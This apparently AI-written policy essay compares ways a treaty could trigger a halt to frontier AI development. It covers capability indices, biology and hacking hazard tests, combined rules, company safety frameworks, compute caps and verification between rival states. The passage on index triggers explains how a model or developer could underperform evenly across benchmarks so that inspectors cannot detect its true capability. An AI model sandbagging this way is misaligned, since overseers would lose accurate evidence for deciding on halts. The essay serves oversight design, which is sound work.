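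*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a LessWrong post, says Anthropic seemed to have made about half a year's normal progress in two months on that internal version. The post acknowledges that Anthropic may work harder on the benchmarks it uses internally, which would inflate the result. The *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes, which summarise Anthropic's documentation, add that few data points connect the internal scores to the public ones.

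Mythos Preview could have been a large jump for Anthropic and still have landed near the industry's trend. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 on the public index in February, when the trend for the best models was 157.1, so Anthropic was about two months behind. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June on the same day as Mythos 5, scored 162.5 when the trend was 162.0.

GPT-5.5 does have an official score, but it is a weaker exception. It was about five weeks behind the general trend, while a stronger version, GPT-5.5 Pro, was about six weeks ahead. The interval around GPT-5.5's lead in hacking is also wide, so the two trends may not have separated for this model.

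The case against the correlation rests mainly on Mythos Preview and on an unofficial estimate of its general ability. If that estimate is about right, anyone using the general index to predict when AI would write attacks this well would have chosen a date about seven months too late, which is a serious error for inspectors.

Even hacking involves several skills. Epoch AI found a clear jump in writing attacks for known flaws but not in finding new ones. After companies began using Mythos Preview, the number of serious flaws they reported did rise, and in May it was 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw.

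### From biology questions to the laboratory

Evidence from biology suggests that general ability does not reliably predict specific dangers. AI systems outscored expert virologists on written questions about laboratory problems, but in Hong and colleagues' trial of 153 novices, access to AI did not significantly help participants complete the central tasks. The systems' knowledge had risen with their general ability, as Ren and colleagues' results would suggest, but their practical help to novices had lagged behind.

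Other trials have found larger effects. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that novices using AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those using the internet alone. Writing a plan is closer to laboratory work than answering questions is, but a novice with a good plan can still fail in the lab.

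Each of these steps weakens the link between the index and the danger. Suppose that, across many models, the index correlated at 0.9 with scores on biology questions, and those scores correlated at 0.5 with how much a model helps novices in the laboratory. If the index were connected to laboratory help only through the questions, it would correlate with that help at 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured laboratory help for enough separate models to calculate a real figure. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial could use models from three companies, so the result cannot be attributed to any one model.

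A trigger based on general ability could therefore come too late for hacking and too early for biology. States could set the cut-off low enough to catch whichever danger arrives first, but they would then halt development well before most of the other dangers were close. Supporters of a generality trigger might accept such an early halt, but it would be harder to persuade a government that expects large benefits from the models that could be built between the cut-off and those later dangers.

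### What an index could do as a trigger

One advantage of an index over a single test is that states can see a cut-off approaching, because the index rises fairly steadily, even after models master a particular benchmark. At 14 points a year, a cut-off set seven points below the level they fear would give them about six months' notice.

The notice is less reliable than it sounds. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that if a new leading model appeared on 1 October, it would probably score between 163 and 172. The forecast was for only a month ahead, but its 90% interval covered the equivalent of nearly eight months of progress.

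States would also need a score before a model became dangerous. Epoch AI normally calculates one after release, and only for models with results on at least four benchmarks. On 1 September, its table still had no entry for Mythos Preview, the model that had caused the most alarm that spring. A treaty could require developers to submit models for testing during training, but then the index would depend on inspections, as a hazard test does.

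A model's score is uncertain even after release. Suppose a treaty had set its cut-off at 162.

| Model | Release in 2026 | ECI score | 90% interval | Would a cut-off of 162 have fired? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | No |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 | No |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 | No |

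The intervals overlap almost completely, so the data cannot show which of the four models is the most capable. The treaty would still have stopped Anthropic because of a half-point difference and let OpenAI continue with Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in. States could instead halt development when the top of a model's interval passes the cut-off, similar to a precautionary designation. All four models would have triggered the halt, which would have begun about seven weeks earlier, with GPT-5.5 Pro.

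Capability estimates tend to be least certain for the strongest models, because few benchmarks are hard enough for them. On the imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.0 and a slope of 3, a rise from 50% to 52% increases estimated capability by 0.03. A rise from 95% to 97% increases it by 0.18, or about four months of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues measured, though a few badly written questions could account for the two-point difference in score.

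Some states might prefer to trigger a halt when progress speeds up, since that could be a sign that AI research is being automated. In simulations, a method tested by Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend using the method alongside other evidence to decide what to investigate. With so many false alarms, it would be hard to justify stopping an industry because of its results.

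No score on the index marks the point at which AI becomes dangerous. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 does not really add the same amount of intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130. The spacing between index scores comes from the statistical model. If Epoch AI split one benchmark into two similar halves, that benchmark would count roughly twice as much, even though no AI model had changed. Epoch AI also says it may revisit the two AI models that anchor the scale. A treaty based on the index would have to freeze the benchmarks, the formula and the anchors, and its members would have to renegotiate them as AI models mastered the old tests.

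The index could also miss a specialised biology model. Epoch AI warns that a model can be very capable in its own field and still score low.

Developers now have reason to train for the benchmarks, which raises the index without an equal rise in ability elsewhere. If the index could trigger a halt, they would want to stay just below the cut-off, as with any fixed score. Holding back on an index is harder than on one exam, because the company has to underperform on dozens of benchmarks, including ones customers use to choose a model. If it underperforms on only a few, inspectors can see that those scores are lower than the formula predicts from the rest. But if it underperforms evenly on all of them, the results fit the formula, and inspectors cannot tell from the scores alone that the model is more capable than it appears.

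## Rules that combine general ability with specific hazards

States do not have to choose between the two kinds of trigger. A combined trigger uses a generality condition and dangerous-capability conditions together, and drafters could build one in four main ways:

- an "either" rule, which halts development if a model meets the general condition or any hazard condition;
- a "both" rule, which halts development only if a model meets the general condition and at least one hazard condition;
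- a gate, in which a general score decides which models get hazard tests, and the hazard tests decide whether to halt;
- a list of hazards with a catch-all clause, which covers any unlisted danger of similar severity.

One hypothetical model plans and carries out long projects in many fields but shows none of the listed dangers. Another, specialised in biology, can help a novice make a weapon but does poorly at nearly everything else.

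| Design | Broad model with no listed danger | Specialised biology model |
|---|---|---|
| Either | Halt | Halt |
| Both | No halt | No halt |
| Gate | Hazard tests, then no halt | No hazard tests and no halt |
| List with a catch-all | Halt only if judges apply the catch-all | Halt |

All four designs would halt development over a broad model that could also help with weapons, so the choice between them matters only when a model meets one condition but not the other. The "both" rule would not trigger a halt in those cases, which looks reckless. But a government can withdraw a dangerous biology model without stopping the rest of the industry, and some states might want to reserve a full halt for systems that are dangerous in more than one way.

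### What each rule misses

The figures in this example are invented. They show how each rule trades missed dangers against false alarms.

Suppose a list covers the routes that account for 70% of the danger from AI, and its tests catch 80% of that danger. The list then catches 56% of the total (0.7 × 0.8) and misses 44%. A general trigger misses 10%, but it would also halt development in response to 40% of harmless models, compared with 10% for the list.

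Suppose also that the two triggers' errors are independent. The "either" rule misses a danger only when both triggers miss it, which happens 0.44 × 0.10, or 4.4%, of the time. It lets a harmless model through only when both triggers do, which happens 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%, of the time, so its false-alarm rate is 46%. The "both" rule catches a danger only when both triggers catch it, which happens 0.56 × 0.9, or 50.4%, of the time, so it misses 49.6% of dangers. Its false-alarm rate is 0.1 × 0.4, or 4%.

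A false alarm on one model would halt the whole industry, so a 46% false-alarm rate is worse than it sounds. If developers built five harmless models in a row and the results were independent, the chance of avoiding a halt would be about 5% under the "either" rule and 82% under the "both" rule.

The triggers' mistakes would probably not be independent, though. The next table shows how the results change with the amount of overlap.

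| How often the triggers make the same mistake | Danger missed: either | Danger missed: both | False alarms: either | False alarms: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 54% | 50% | 0% |
| As often as chance predicts | 4.4% | 49.6% | 46% | 4% |
| As often as possible | 10% | 44% | 40% | 10% |

When the triggers overlap the most, combining them has no benefit, because the "either" rule does exactly as well as the general trigger alone and the "both" rule does exactly as well as the list alone.

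How often both triggers miss the same model depends on why they fail. A general trigger would miss the specialised biology model, but a weapons test would catch it. A list of specific hazards would miss a broad model with an unlisted route to harm, but a general trigger might catch it. Both triggers would probably fail if a model deliberately underperformed, if testers used a poor harness or if a developer hid the model. The "either" rule therefore protects much better against a gap in the list than against deception.

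The example also shows that the two sides would have to disagree about how much of the danger comes from unlisted routes. In the example these routes account for 30% of the danger, so even perfect hazard tests would miss that much. If the list covered 95% of the danger and the tests caught 95% of that, the list alone would miss about 10%, the same as the general trigger, and would raise a quarter as many false alarms. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, because nobody can measure the danger from routes that no one has thought of.

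A gate can't reduce the 44% of the danger that the list misses, because the decision still depends on the hazard tests. If the gate let an extra 1% of the danger go untested, the total missed would rise to about 44.6%. The gate does spare developers of weak models expensive trials. A catch-all clause could lower the total missed to 29% if judges used it to catch half of the unlisted danger, though they would probably also stop some harmless models.

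### Companies that use a gate

Magic, a company that develops AI for programming, sets a threshold in its AGI Readiness Policy of 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. If a model scores above that at the end of a training run, Magic must add a full set of hazard evaluations and planned safeguards to the policy before releasing the model or developing it much further. The evaluations would cover cyberattacks, AI research, models that copy themselves and operate on their own, and possibly biological weapons. If the evaluations are not ready when a model passes the threshold, Magic commits to halting further development until they are. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025 version) quotes these terms.

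This lets the benchmark score trigger a halt by itself, although Magic can end the halt by finishing its evaluations. It also gives the company a reason to prepare. Once the score triggers a halt, Magic can't continue while a hazard test is missing, whereas a rule based only on hazard tests wouldn't stop a company that had never written the test. The policy's weakness is that a programming score is a narrow measure of general ability, and a model could be mediocre at programming and still know a great deal of biology.

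METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are well behind the leaders, avoids this problem. A company that adopts it can rely on cheap tests only while its models meet three conditions:

- They score below every cut-off on a set of general benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics and programming.
- They score below every cut-off on cheap tests related to hazards, such as questions about laboratory procedures.
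- They have had no special training on chemical or biological data.

If a model breaks any of these conditions, the company must begin full hazard testing. The template therefore uses an "either" rule to trigger tests, not a halt. The condition on training data would catch many specialised biology models that a general score would miss.

METR's template leaves the cut-offs blank but suggests setting them below the scores of the best models of early 2024. It gives the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet's LiveCodeBench score as 48.8%, so Magic's cut-off of 50% was close to the level of a leading model in mid-2024. The template uses LiveCodeBench as an early sign of a specific hazard, research automation, while Magic uses it as a measure of general ability, to judge whether a model is approaching the frontier.

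Once full testing begins, the template requires the company to write a safety case before it trains a stronger model. The safety case must show that the model will not cross any hazard threshold for which the company lacks safeguards, and an outside organisation must approve it. The company must halt development when it reaches the limit of what the approved safety case covers. It must also halt if it can't confirm, within four weeks of starting the evaluations, that its security is good enough for the model's capabilities.

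Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 also start with tests that take less work. According to METR, G42 presumes that its model is below a hazard threshold if it scores lower on relevant benchmarks than another company's model that evaluators have definitively found to be below it. This saves a great deal of testing, but if the evaluators were wrong about the other model, G42 would repeat their mistake.

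Gates like these are most useful for companies that are catching up. The leading models of 2026 would almost certainly exceed any cut-off based on early 2024, so the outcome for their developers depends entirely on the hazard tests.

### The European category and a conditional treaty

The EU AI Act has a category for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes these as models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The rule uses computation in place of a score for general ability, since models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. A specialised biology model would probably fall outside the category, however dangerous it was.

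Developers in this category can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the law. Under its main provisions, which METR quotes, signatories must define measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one level that the model has not reached. They may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable.

This is close to a halt trigger, but the developer makes the first judgement about what is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

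Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty that would take the decision to pause away from developers. Government AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and audit every model above it, both at intervals during development and at the end. The audits would cover any unacceptable risk from misuse, malfunction or loss of control, so the proposal combines a compute gate with a catch-all clause. If an institute found such a risk, the country concerned would have to make the developer pause. The treaty would cover military and civilian models, and its proponents think it would need both the United States and China to be effective.

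Agreeing on a compute threshold would be hard, since the earlier proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed start regulating models at anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. The treaty proposal is also unclear about the burden of proof. It says that institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but it requires a pause only if they determine that it does. An institute might well be unable to conclude either. Scholefield and colleagues note that the UK's institute has said evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. The treaty might therefore stop nearly every model above the threshold or very few, depending on whether a pause required only doubt about safety or proof of danger.

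A compute threshold also goes out of date as algorithms improve. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest using general ability to correct for this. Regulators would run a broad set of capability tests and lower the threshold when a model reached a given level of performance with less computation than before. Al Ramiah and colleagues reject hazard tests as the main trigger because these cannot cover unknown kinds of failure. A general score would not start a halt in their scheme, so nobody would have to decide which score was dangerous. But a mistaken score would still move the threshold, and they recommend a substantial safety margin until the tests improve.

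### A limit that waits for neither trigger

Scher and colleagues would apply their cap of 10²⁴ operations from the start rather than wait for either kind of trigger, because they think a rule that waits for evidence of danger may act too late. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people use it as well as what developers train, which requires much more intrusive monitoring. Delay also lets more chips spread around the world and gives states time to build secret facilities.

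The break-in at Hugging Face gives this argument some support, because the harm arose during the test meant to measure the danger. But a ban on large training runs sacrifices a lot to prevent incidents of that size. In the terms of the worked example, a compute limit misses very little but has a very high false-alarm rate.

Limiting computation would not be enough by itself. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, a developer could stay within the 10²⁴ limit and train a model as capable as one that takes about 8 × 10²⁵ operations today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable, with exceptions for specific applications such as self-driving cars. Governments would check compliance through interviews with researchers,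 whistleblower programmes and intelligence work.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their treaty people would lose the benefits of more capable AI, perhaps for decades. The United States would give up its lead, companies and financial markets would suffer, and inspections could expose sensitive information. Governments could also abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers, though Scher and colleagues think a race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule. They accept that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet and suggest building up to it in stages.

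A limit like this also has no obvious end. A company can end a halt over cyberattacks by showing that its safeguards work, but fixing one hazard would not end a limit on general development. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked at earlier arms-control and environmental treaties and found none that set out specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. He recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for resuming development safely. States could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. An "either" rule would need similar provisions for halts triggered by a general score.

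### Lists and catch-all clauses in chemical weapons law

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, combines lists of specific chemicals with a broad definition of a chemical weapon. The lists, called schedules, name toxic chemicals and the ingredients used to make them. States must declare their work with these chemicals, and international inspectors visit the sites. Under the definition's "general-purpose criterion", any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon, whether or not it is listed, unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and has only types and amounts that fit that purpose.

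Soviet scientists developed the Novichok nerve agents in secret. One of the scientists, Vil Mirzayanov, revealed the programme in the early 1990s, before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, but the convention's schedules of listed chemicals still left the agents out. In March 2018, attackers used a Novichok agent against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The convention's members agreed in November 2019 to list Novichok agents, the first chemicals they had ever added to the schedules, and the change took effect in June 2020. That August, someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a closely related agent that, according to the organisation that enforces the convention, was still not listed.

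The catch-all clause made it illegal all along to use an unlisted nerve agent as a weapon, but it did much less to give warning. The strictest declarations and inspections apply only to listed chemicals, so Novichok agents fell outside the system most likely to detect them. The members also took more than 25 years to list a danger that a scientist had already made public. AI models change far faster than nerve agents, so an AI treaty would need a much quicker way to revise its list.

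A catch-all clause in an AI treaty would face two further problems. First, somebody would have to look for unlisted dangers. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, although the scores reflect written commitments and not necessarily practice. Second, the general-purpose criterion depends on intent. Nerve agents have very few peaceful uses, but a developer can name a legitimate purpose for almost any AI model. The clause would therefore have to refer to what a model can do, for example by covering any ability likely to cause as much harm as a listed one. Judges would then have to decide how dangerous a broadly capable model was without a specific hazard to test for, as they would under a generality trigger.

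### What rival states could check

Governments keep many tests of whether an AI can help make weapons secret, because the questions and results could help someone make one. They can be much more open about tests of general ability. Scholefield and colleagues report a proposal in which private auditors with the same access as ordinary users would run benchmarks, while public officials with security clearance would run the tests for critical risks. A rival state could then repeat many of the general tests but would have to take the weapons results largely on trust.

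| Design | What a rival could check | What it would have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Either | Whether a model's general score has passed the cut-off | A finding that a model below the cut-off has no listed hazard |
| Both | Whether a model's general score has passed the cut-off | The hazard finding, which can prevent a halt |
| Gate | Whether the developer has to run hazard tests | The results of those tests |
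| List with a catch-all | Some of the less sensitive hazard tests | The other results, and the judges' view of unlisted dangers |
| Compute limit | How many chips a country has declared and how it uses them | That the country has no hidden chips |

The "both" rule would be the hardest to enforce between rivals. A state that wanted to continue could admit that its model had passed the general cut-off but deny that it was dangerous, and outsiders could not prove otherwise. Under the "either" rule, that denial would not prevent a halt, because the general score alone would trigger one. The "either" rule therefore depends less on trust, although it causes far more false alarms.

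General scores would still be somewhat hard to check. Outsiders can test a model that is on sale, but a halt often has to apply to models still in development. Outsiders could not have tested the unnamed research model behind most of the July attack, for example, because OpenAI never intended to release it. The questions also have to stay private until the test, or developers could train on them. Rival states would probably have to write new questions together, agree on a harness and watch the test take place. Even then, a model or its developer might aim for a low score.

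Scholefield and colleagues expect that national safety institutes would have to accept each other's weapons-related findings, because the most sensitive tests may be possible only in the developer's home country. The British and American institutes have already tested models together, including OpenAI's o1. But Britain and the United States are close allies, so their cooperation is weak evidence that China and the United States would accept each other's findings.

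Finke argues that the more accurately a condition for relaxing a limit reflects the real danger, the harder it generally is to verify. The same seems true of conditions for starting a halt, which helps to explain the appeal of compute limits. A secret trial with novices may provide strong evidence about weapons risk, but a rival can't easily check it. Inspectors can estimate the amount of computation without learning how the model works or what weapons information it contains, though that amount is much weaker evidence of the risk.

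Inspectors would still need a lot of access. Scher and colleagues would ban groups of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. At first, inspectors would probably need continuous physical access to the chips, because devices for monitoring them remotely are not ready. For suspected secret sites, the treaty could borrow the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections, which let one member demand an inspection of another at short notice, though no member asked for one in that convention's first 25 years.
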